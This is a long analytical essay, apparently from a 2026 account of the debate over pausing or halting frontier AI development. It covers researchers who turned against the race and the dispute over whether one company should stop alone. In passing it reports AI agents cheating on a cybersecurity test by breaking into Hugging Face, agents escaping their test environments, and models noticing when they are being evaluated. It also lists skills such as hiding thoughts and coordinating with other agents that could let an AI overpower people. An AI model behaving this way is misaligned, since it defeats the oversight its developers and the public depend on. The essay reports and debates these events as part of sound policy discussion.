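According to MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI published an article in The Hill, a newspaper widely read in Congress, urging the United States to lead a global halt. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson closed a public debate, with Soares on the panel, by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

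In October MIRI updated a memo for policymakers that collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures. MIRI reads them as evidence that China has been consistently willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. This is a useful answer to Americans who assume that China would never negotiate. But the draft treaty would require China to let American inspectors decide which Chinese training runs may begin, and the United States to give Chinese inspectors the same power.

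## AI builders who came to favour stopping

MIRI never trained a frontier model, so engineers had an easy reason to ignore its advice. That reason doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Connor Leahy, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon or Geoffrey Irving, who all worked on AI before they began to criticise how companies develop it. The six want different things, and not all have asked for a stop. Bill Joy had turned against his own industry in 2000, but he built computer systems, not AI.

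### The danger was closer than they thought

Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, worked on neural networks for decades while most of his field thought they led nowhere. In 1986 he and two colleagues popularised backpropagation, which developers still use to train AI. It works out how much each number in a network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust the numbers to reduce it. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition competition with a network called AlexNet. Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* dates the rise of modern AI from that win.

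Hinton joined Google in 2013 and long expected machines to take 30 to 50 years, or even longer, to overtake human intelligence. He told The New York Times in May 2023 that he no longer thought so. He had just left Google so he could speak without worrying about the effect on the company. He said part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it.

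He had changed his mind for two reasons. Google's language models could explain why a joke was funny, and his attempts to make computers learn more like brains had led him to suspect that computers already had the better method. Ten thousand copies of a neural network can each train on different data and then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights, whereas a professor can pass on what she knows only through language, a few words at a time.

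That is a reason to expect smarter machines soon, but it doesn't show what they will do or who will control them. Hinton has worried about both. Scientific American quoted him as finding it hard to see how to "prevent the bad actors from using [AI] for bad things", and in December 2024 he put the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%.

When he left Google, Hinton said that it might be sensible to stop developing these systems but naive to think that anyone would. By October 2025 he was willing to ask for a stop, and he and Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that a year later both joined 400 scientists who wanted an international AI regulator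 and public reporting of AI security breaches. Creating a regulator wouldn't commit anyone to a halt, though the regulator could impose one.

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. His group in Montreal introduced "attention", which today's language models depend on. It lets a neural network pick out the words that matter most for the one it is working on.

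In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) described his earlier attitude as motivated reasoning. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time, because he needed to believe this to keep doing work he loved. ChatGPT made the belief too hard to hold, because he realised that the field was much closer than he had assumed to capable systems that nobody knew how to control. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned them earlier.

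Yoshua Bengio was the first signatory of the six-month pause letter in 2023. That May he told the BBC he felt "lost", according to Fortune (2023). By October 2026 he was briefing the United Nations Security Council on the summer's incidents. Afterwards he wrote: "We need to slow down. No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable."

Taken literally, the second sentence would rule out all AI research, including his own, because nobody can prove that a risk is zero. The Statement on Superintelligence requires broad scientific agreement, a standard that researchers could conceivably meet.

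Bengio also rejected the arguments that keep the race going, namely that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China and that only one particular American company would use it morally. He didn't expect governments to regulate in time, so he asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

### Bengio's other kind of AI

Bengio is still building AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing what he calls "Scientist AI". Companies train today's models first to imitate human writing and then to give answers people like. In *Introducing LawZero*, he questioned whether it was wise to keep copying humans, with their biases and talent for deception, as machines approach or pass human ability. He wants an AI that learns to understand, explain and predict, and has no goals of its own.

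Suppose a health minister wants to end a measles outbreak. An AI agent might order vaccines and email every hospital. A Scientist AI would estimate how likely each plan was to work and let the minister choose.

This is close to the "tool AI" that Holden Karnofsky recommended to the Singularity Institute in 2012. Yudkowsky's reply still applies, because the minister can't check the reasoning of a mind much smarter than hers. Bengio hopes that an AI trained to model what is true would have no motive to mislead her, but no one has been able to test that on an AI more intelligent than its makers. Someone could also connect a Scientist AI to a program that carried out whatever the AI predicted would work.

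Bengio accepts that a safe method could still do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons", as Fortune (2026) reported in January. LawZero therefore has a board to help decide whom it works with and what it shares.

Unlike Anthropic, he doesn't think he has to compete at the frontier to make AI safer. But he describes LawZero as running its own race, "to avoid catastrophic loss of control". Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October, and he plans to raise billions more. He may well be right that the researchers he urged to resign should leave, but he was also recruiting when he told them that groups like LawZero lacked time and "people like you".

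### Good behaviour that didn't carry over

Leahy, a German-American programmer, was a student in Munich in 2019 when he reproduced GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released in full because it feared misuse. He planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and MIRI. He still didn't think the model was very dangerous, but he now thought the field needed a habit of caution before somebody built a dangerous one.

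A year later he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who built free alternatives to OpenAI's GPT-3 and did publish them. He argued that a public version would add little danger, because large companies could already make such models, and that it would let independent researchers study how the models work and fail.

By 2023 Leahy was running Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and calling for a moratorium on frontier training runs, enforced by a cap on computing power. He thought companies had made their models more polite without making them any less alien, and he compared the politeness to a smiling mask that stays on until someone types something unexpected.

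Irving has an example of this from his own work. As a safety researcher at OpenAI, he helped develop the training of language models on people's ratings of their answers. The method was meant to make AI do what people want, and it later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Irving then moved to DeepMind. In a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he told Tom Reed about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. The team had trained it, with fair success, to answer factual questions and avoid racism. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered questions without being racist, but it readily wrote "incredibly horrible poetry about racism".

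The team could fix Sparrow because the failure was obvious and harmless. Irving fears a failure of the same kind when AI passes human level, since every experiment so far has involved models that are still below it in important ways. He and Dario Amodei argued about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew, while Irving expected an abrupt change once models became cleverer than their supervisors. Irving concedes that better models may generalise better, but thinks companies are relying on this too heavily.

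He also pointed out that a team that trains a disappointingly stupid model can notice and try again, but it may not get another attempt if it trains a superintelligence with bad goals.

Irving had these doubts long before he asked for a pause, and he has never given up on alignment. TIME reported in 2024 that he considered it a solvable problem and thought researchers were making slow progress on it. After eight years in industry, he had concluded that companies could not put safety ahead of economic pressure even if they wanted to, so he had joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, mainly to work on policy. He later co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that studies alignment. By June 2026 he thought superintelligence could arrive in two to three years, but that it might take 10 to 20.

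In October, Irving (2026) wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, and that "the time to pause AI development is now". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks an AI would need only four skills to do this: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AI agents. He argues that companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these.

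Irving's 50% expressed his view that the most basic disagreements about AI are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course. He did not calculate the figure, and said he wasn't claiming precision. Someone who knew nothing about the subject might also say 50%, so his reasons deserve more attention than the number.

If people succeed in aligning superintelligence, Irving still expects it to cure ageing and make it possible to upload human minds, and he expects to be uploaded himself eventually. Yudkowsky wanted much the same from the Singularity in 2000. But Irving adds that anyone who stays in an ordinary body will be "essentially irrelevant to the economy", and that market forces alone won't guarantee such people a good life.

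### Losing trust in their employers

Kokotajlo was only loosely an AI builder. He trained as a philosopher and was forecasting the future of AI before he joined OpenAI in 2022, where he worked on governance. He had hoped the company would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI, but he resigned in April 2024, writing that he had lost confidence that it would.

OpenAI was then asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The company dropped the demand after the press reported it.

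That June he and other current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They wanted companies to stop enforcing promises to stay silent about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and outside experts, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed.

Kokotajlo is now best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI company slows down in time and humanity survives. He and his co-writers warned that this ending was a guess about how people might muddle through and that they were not recommending it.

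Coxon hopes to do similar work. He is a 27-year-old British mathematician who spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, when it learns from huge quantities of text. Many of the researchers who had left AI companies with a public warning had worked on safety, but Coxon's job was to make models more capable.

He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. The Wall Street Journal, which Common Dreams quoted, reported that he thought Anthropic's efforts were earnest but had come to believe that no company could develop such AI responsibly. He resigned on 8 September, after four months.

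He gave his reasons in an interview with TIME, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. He left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single discovery. As evidence of the speed, he cited OpenAI's recent announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it at once for 88 hours. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence of the lack of control.

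Asked whether he regretted his work, he said "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

Coxon's complaint about his employers was narrower than his most famous line suggests. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly", but he also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He was afraid that it would have to, because companies under pressure to race cut corners. His criticism of Anthropic is consistent with what he had seen there if he thinks that joining the race is itself irresponsible, however carefully a company then behaves.

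### What each of them has asked for

These requests run from the mildest to the most restrictive.

| | Position | Request |
|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo** | Warning | Employees should be free to tell the public about risks (June 2024) |
| **Coxon** | Pacing | Companies should at least agree not to accelerate AI that improves itself; a temporary ban on improving models may be necessary (September 2026) |
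| **Irving** | Pause | Pause now, with a longer pause across several countries if governments can agree on one (June and October 2026) |
| **Hinton** | Prohibition of superintelligence | No superintelligence without scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support (October 2025); an international regulator (October 2026) |
| **Bengio** | Prohibition of superintelligence | The same as Hinton, and slower development in the meantime (October 2026) |
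| **Leahy** | Halt | A moratorium on frontier training runs, enforced by a cap on computing power (2023) |

Leahy's position is closest to MIRI's, since he would stop the training runs themselves. The others are harder to rank than they look in a table. Coxon's ban would be temporary, unlike the prohibition Hinton and Bengio backed, but while it lasted, no company could make its models more capable in any way.

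### Did Coxon offer a remedy?

Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post caught the public's attention when many earlier warnings had not. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Fortune also published the best-known complaint about the post. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that Coxon did not say what anyone should do, such as which project to shut down, which law to pass or which executive should resign. Forlini added that he produced no emails or screenshots showing that a company had ignored a danger. Forlini thought he was therefore more likely to cause anxiety than change, and quoted a journalist who expected the fear to lead to "terrible policy".

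The first part of the complaint is mostly wrong. Revkin (2026) reproduced Coxon's whole thread in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote there that the Hugging Face attack had made "pacing agreements between U.S. labs more viable", and that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". CTech's *Gambling with our lives* put the ban near the top. In the TIME interview, Coxon also said that the leading companies should at minimum agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, the use of powerful AI to build still more powerful AI.

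Coxon only outlined these remedies, without saying who would impose the ban, how inspectors would recognise an improvement, or what would end the ban. A legislator could have looked for those details elsewhere, such as in MIRI's draft treaty.

Forlini was right about the lack of proof, since Coxon revealed no wrongdoing that an investigator could check. She gave him credit for making it easier for other researchers to speak and for giving up his Anthropic shares.

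### What an insider can know

Coxon's testimony is most useful on what outsiders can't see. He could see how quickly unreleased models were improving and how often they noticed they were being tested, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also knew what his colleagues said in private. Those colleagues could contradict his claim that they really fear extinction and aren't saying so to advertise their product.

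Instead, some of them confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

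Insiders have much less of an advantage in predicting what a superintelligence would do, since nobody has worked with one. They have also been wrong about timing. The computer scientist Cal Newport recalled in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that in 2023 he heard about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

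People who share the same fear can still disagree about what to do. Hubinger gave a frightening estimate but stayed at Anthropic, which he believed was trying its best. Coxon gave a different explanation for why people stayed, describing an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which they accept the race and try to do their own part as safely as they can.

Some of the witnesses are easier to believe because they risked or gave up money. Kokotajlo risked most of what his family owned. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He kept shares in OpenAI, but a ban on better models would probably make them less valuable, so he is arguing against his own financial interest. Hinton gave up a senior position, though at 75 and with his reputation secure he had less to lose. Bengio and Irving, however, now lead organisations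 that need staff and funding to work on the problem they describe.

The main difficulty is that the witnesses are self-selected, so their resignations can show that serious people are worried, but not how many. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them are badly frightened, and one in ten of those resigns in public. The world hears five warnings. It would also hear five if 500 were frightened but only one in a hundred of them resigned, because the pay is good and everyone else is staying.

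The researchers who stay are a selected group too. People who think AI will kill everyone are less likely to apply to an AI company, and those who work there have a strong financial reason to conclude that it won't.

### Two builders who disagree

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and led AI research at Meta before leaving to start his own company. Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain, one of the laboratories that later merged into Google DeepMind. In April 2023 they held a public conversation to explain why they thought the six-month pause was a bad idea.

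LeCun doesn't believe a clever machine would want to take over. He argues that the desire to dominate is separate from intelligence, that humans have it because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers won't need to build it in. They can give machines objectives and limits, and improve these through experience. Jet engines became extremely reliable this way, without anyone proving in advance that they would be safe. He also thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text instead of from the physical world.

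His last point has not held up well. Teams of AI agents now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, even if language models fail to understand some things about the physical world. His argument about motives doesn't depend on that point, and it is still a fair answer to anyone who thinks an AI will develop human ambition. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any such ambition, to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

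Ng thinks governments should regulate the uses of an electric motor, such as blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs, rather than the motor itself, because its inventor can't know what everyone will do with it. He applied the same reasoning to AI models. In 2023 he also thought that only governments could enforce a pause, that halting a technology they didn't understand would set a terrible precedent, and that people would meanwhile lose the benefits of better AI in education and medicine.

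A rule that covers only finished products works for dangers that begin when somebody uses one. But one of the two models that escaped at OpenAI was an unreleased research system, according to Fortune (2026), so such a rule would have come too late to prevent the damage the model did.

LeCun runs an AI company and Ng invests in AI companies, so both have interests of their own, but they are as well qualified as Hinton and Bengio to judge how neural networks learn. If four people with that much expertise divide evenly, outsiders have to compare the arguments, because they can't settle the question by choosing the most distinguished expert.

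### What researchers say when somebody asks all of them

A survey avoids some of the problem with volunteers because its researchers choose whom to ask. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removed the worry about giving a rival the lead.

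About 35% of respondents preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. There was no option to stop, and only about 5% chose "much slower", the closest available answer to a halt.

In the same survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how Grace and her colleagues phrased the question. At least some of them must have wanted progress to continue at the same speed or faster despite seeing this risk.

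Only about 15% of the people invited took part, so even here respondents partly selected themselves. The survey is also three years old. Respondents answered it before AI agents began breaking out of their developers' systems, at a time when many still thought, as Hinton once had, that human-level AI was decades away.

The evidence since then comes from people describing their acquaintances. Marks wrote in September 2026 that many employees of AI companies "desperately want to slow down". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", told Fortune in July that "they don't want a pause". Both could be right, because a person can want to slow down without wanting a pause. To measure how many researchers want each, a new survey would need to offer slowing, pausing and stopping as separate answers.

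## Autumn 2026: should one company stop alone?

Most people who wanted slower AI development in 2026 wanted every company to slow down together, but they disagreed about what one company should do while the others carried on. Scott Alexander thought too many of them now expected a company to stop immediately, whatever its rivals did. He argued against this on 31 October in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), using his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

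### Alexander's two plans

Alexander supports a halt. His "Plan A" is a worldwide pause, lasting decades if possible, while people solve alignment or make humans more intelligent. His "Plan C" applies if the world never agrees to a pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together to do alignment research, then release a superintelligence just before a company that doesn't take alignment seriously caught up.

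A company with a six-month lead could stop for about six months before its rivals caught up. Alexander wants it to stop as late as possible, because researchers could then study AIs on the brink of superintelligence. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can stop the race.

As he defines it, SURA makes three demands:

- A company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to go on without it.
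- Its employees should resign, even if they work on alignment and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI, even if it expects other countries to continue.

Alexander believes these demands would damage Plan C while doing little or nothing to make Plan A more likely. A company would give up its lead by stopping early, and would have nobody to use that lead well if its alignment researchers resigned.

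Some invented figures show why this worries him. Suppose a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival, while Plan C would give it a 50% chance if there is no pause. The total chance of survival is then 58%, 40 points of which come from Plan C. A campaign that raised the chance of a global pause to 22% but cut survival under Plan C to 40% would lower the total to 51%.

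He agrees that Plan A deserved more effort once ChatGPT had drawn the public's attention to AI. But he complains that newcomers don't know Plan C was the usual plan before then, and that some think it is a trick by people who want to speed AI up.

The blogger Nicholas Decker agreed with him two days later in *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026). Decker argued that monitoring and delays are expensive, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he expected the companies behind them to catch up and everyone to take more risks. For at least the next three years, he also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone, which would be a reason to save the lead for later. Mechanize, the automation company whose staff criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

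### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

He accepted that Plan A is the best plan, that it will probably fail, and that a large share of humanity's chances therefore depends on other plans. He called this Alexander's strongest point. But he denied that pressure to stop must ruin the fallback. He thought extreme versions of SURA could ruin it, while reasonable ones would probably help both plans, though he was unsure of this. He also argued that advances in AI capabilities use up time everyone needs, so a company that races to protect its lead brings the deadline closer.

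Mowshowitz thinks public resignations obviously work. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. He said this soon after viral warnings from former researchers and several resignations. But OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had worked together to break out of their test environments, which would have alarmed Altman even if nobody had resigned.

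### Irving's conditional stop

Geoffrey Irving, who had called for a pause in October, thought Alexander had chosen an easy target. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), published on 3 November, he described a stop that a company could reverse:

1. The company announces that it has stopped capability research, meaning work that makes models more capable. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or small experiments as well.
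2. It defines the stop itself, to fit its existing teams and projects. This is much easier than first agreeing on a definition with competitors. The company offers to work with others later to strengthen the definition.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and to products instead of firing them.
4. If the stop doesn't lead others to stop, the company resumes training.

Alexander defined SURA as having no plan for a race that continues, so his definition excludes Irving's version. Irving wrote that Alexander admitted this deep in the post. In Irving's version, the company keeps its alignment researchers, still earns money from its products and can return to the race, which answers much of what Alexander feared.

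Alexander and Irving still disagree about when to use the lead. If a company is six months ahead and stops for two months, it has about four months of lead left for the end, when Alexander thinks alignment research would be most productive. Irving would give up the two months for a chance that the other companies stop too.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wants a country to do something similar. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), it recommended pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, the project recommended resuming development as slowly as possible without losing.

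### Two companies with made-up payoffs

Suppose only two companies can build superintelligence, and one of them is careful and slightly ahead. The table gives humanity's chance of survival, in per cent, for each policy the careful company might choose. All the figures are invented.

| The careful company's policy | If its rival is willing to stop | If its rival races on |
|---|---|---|
| Race, and use the lead for safety at the end | 50 | 50 |
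| Stop first, and resume if the rival doesn't follow | 90 | 45 |
| Stop for good | 90 | 30 |
| Keep racing, but promise to stop if the rival agrees to | 90 | 50 |

If the rival is willing to stop with probability *p*, stopping first gives 90*p* + 45(1 − *p*), which is better than racing when *p* is above one in nine. Stopping for good gives 90*p* + 30(1 − *p*), which is better than racing only when *p* is above one in three.

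At a 20% chance, racing scores 50, stopping first 54 and stopping for good 42. At 5%, stopping first falls to about 47, so racing scores higher.

A permanent stop could still be the best choice if it were much more persuasive than a temporary one. A rival can wait out a stop it expects to end in two months, but it may take a company that has given up the race more seriously. If a permanent stop had a 50% chance of persuading the rival to stop too, it would score 60.

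The promise scores highest, at 58 for a 20% chance, and the company loses nothing if the rival refuses. That score holds only if the company would keep the promise. If it would fail to act half the time, even when its rival was willing, the score drops to 54, the same as for stopping first.

The most important assumption is how much safety is lost when the careful company loses its lead. Someone who thinks Plan C is nearly hopeless might replace the 50, 45 and 30 in the table with 5, 4 and 3. Stopping for good would then beat racing if the rival had at least a 2.3% chance of following. The rival would have to be much more likely to follow to justify giving up the lead if a careful leader makes a great difference.

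The odds get worse with more rivals. If four companies each had an independent 70% chance of following, the chance that all four would follow would be only 24%. The example also assumes that the companies care only about survival, but stopping would cost them money.

### How would a company know that the others had stopped?

Irving disputes the argument that a company willing to stop alone should be even more willing to stop on condition that its rivals do, since it would give up less. An unconditional stop needs only the company's own decision, but to keep a conditional promise, the company must judge what its rivals are doing and how they will respond to its moves. The evidence will be ambiguous, and he doesn't think companies tend to act on ambiguous evidence.

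The events of autumn 2026 show how hard the judgement would be. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI says that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, and that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic then postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January.

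It was unclear whether Anthropic had followed OpenAI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives Anthropic's reasons as protecting the model's weights from theft and improving alignment. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay, and its other research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thought this estimate was slightly too low. An OpenAI executive who had promised to keep waiting if Anthropic stopped could have argued that it had stopped or that it hadn't.

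Companies also lack a good common measure for setting limits. OpenAI has suggested "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admitted that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses much of what a model gains from reasoning step by step. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

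Irving's own plan has the same problem, because the company must still decide at step 4 whether others have followed. It will be losing money and falling behind competitors while it decides, so it may be quick to conclude that they haven't. But the plan at least begins with a real stop, which rivals can see before they decide whether to believe it.

Neither company had adopted the plan by early December. Anthropic had warned in June that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). At the end of November, Dario Amodei still rejected a pause. Altman and Greg Brockman wanted shared standards so that a careful company would not fall behind. Anthropic did take a step that resembles part of Irving's plan. Besides the delay, it was moving a significant number of researchers from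 capabilities to alignment and safety, as a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

The founders of OpenAI used this claim as a reason to start a company, while Alexander uses it as a reason not to leave a race that several companies have already joined. His version is more convincing because well-funded rivals would remain if one laboratory stopped in 2026.

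The claim assumes that rivals will carry on if one company stops. Amodei still believes this about authoritarian states. Alexander accepts that rivals would probably carry on, though he hopes a treaty will get them to stop. Irving would stop and see whether rivals do carry on.

Alexander's Plan C also assumes that a careful company can get far enough ahead. In 2015 he argued that the careless Dr Amoral would beat Dr Good in a fair race. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If both are right, the leading company's head start would be too short for that work.

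Finally, the careful company has to be able to use its position to make AI safer. Amodei is the most confident that it can. He compares the opposite view to "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", and believes that developers' choices determine most of the risk. Alexander needs only a reasonable chance that Amodei is right. Irving must also think a careful competitor has some value, since his company resumes racing if nobody follows. MIRI rejects the premise for any AI built with present methods. Mowshowitz is unsure about alignment but considers Anthropic's standards far too low. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he added that a company could encourage good practices from second place, without advancing the frontier.

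Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the idea that some companies are the good ones. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) argued that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the race, since supporters of both think they are the good guys and should therefore accelerate. Vitalik also used one of Alexander's own old essays against him, which said that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as logical argument, to methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Vitalik thought a race to build superintelligence was, like violence, a method that works equally well for anyone.

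Alexander replied that he wanted a bargain first, and that failing to get one is no reason to surrender. He would like every country to disarm, but he wouldn't ask one to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs, or ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, answered with the analogy of a country that stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction so that it can seize power before another country does.

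Both sets of analogies assume an answer to the question in dispute. Alexander's analogies work only if a careful company's superintelligence would be much less dangerous than its rival's, and Pace's work only if the careful company's would be nearly as likely to kill everyone as the rival's.

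## Is the pessimism about technology or about the people in charge of it?

Alexander wants a careful company to keep its lead because he thinks its superintelligence would be safer than a careless rival's. Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of their book's online supplement, they write that an AI's preferences "aren’t sneezed onto it by whoever’s standing closest". A developer who doesn't know how to give an AI a particular goal can't pass on good intentions to it.

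The call for a halt can be read as distrust of the people in charge of the technology, even though it sounds like a complaint about the technology itself. On this reading, its advocates still have faith in technology and nothing against superintelligence, but they have lost faith in the ability of today's companies and governments to handle it.

### What they say about the goal

Soares put his view in the title of a 2022 essay, "Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient". He hoped for a future that people today would find very strange, and he wanted humanity's moral views to keep improving instead of staying fixed at today's preferences. He expected a catastrophe by default, but one of his practical conclusions was that humanity shouldn't permanently give up on building superintelligence. MIRI cites the essay's argument in the 2024 footnote that calls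 permanent abstention a tragedy.

Yudkowsky's best-known list of reasons for despair, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", also dates from 2022. In the version MIRI now publishes, he writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work, "we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months". MIRI edited the text in 2025, but the original post already included the textbook example and the remark that people might solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky wrote that post nine months before he called for a worldwide halt, so he can't have added these points to make the halt sound temporary.

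Even Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't "opposed to building ASI". It makes this part of its accusation that they are hiding an anti-human worldview.

### Why well-meaning people make bad decisions

Yudkowsky's short 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* sets out his theory of how institutions fail. Sometimes the people who make a decision gain nothing by making it well. Sometimes they can't get information that somebody else has, or can't tell whether to trust it. And sometimes everyone would benefit from changing together, but anyone who changes alone loses.

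One of his main examples concerns babies with short bowel syndrome, who can't absorb enough food and need nutrients delivered directly into the blood. The usual American mixture got its fat from soybean oil. The body is bad at turning soybean fats into some of the fats a baby needs, and the mixture could damage the liver. A European product called Omegaven used fish oil instead, but American regulators had not approved it.

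This could go on for years even if everyone involved wanted to save the babies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the standard mixture kills 30 babies in 100 and the fish oil kills 10. A doctor who uses the standard mixture has followed accepted practice, so nobody blames her for the 30 deaths. If she switches, people may blame her for the 10. Nobody will thank her for saving the other 20, because nobody can tell which of the surviving babies would have died on the standard mixture. Parents would choose the fish oil, but most have never heard of it.

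Yudkowsky's theory doesn't require anyone to be wicked or stupid. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, he considers the cynical explanation that the doctors and parents don't really care, and warns readers against "false cynicism".

An official who delays a new AI model is in much the same position as the doctor. Voters can see the jobs and medicines they had to wait for, but not the catastrophe that didn't happen. A company that stops alone loses customers to rivals that carry on, whatever its head privately believes.

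The US Food and Drug Administration approved Omegaven in 2018, the year after the book came out. So bad systems can correct themselves, although this one took years to fix a problem with a known remedy.

Another of the book's examples shows a weakness in the theory. Yudkowsky wrote that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars in growth, and that he had spotted the mistake without being an economist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, accepted the example and explained that even insiders who knew an outside critic was right would find it hard to act on that. But *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argued that Yudkowsky had got the case wrong, and that this undermined a key point of the book. One bad example doesn't refute a theory about incentives, but it does show how easily someone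 with a good explanation of why experts fail can apply it to experts who haven't. AI engineers could fairly ask whether Yudkowsky has made the same mistake about them.

### Waiting for an alarm

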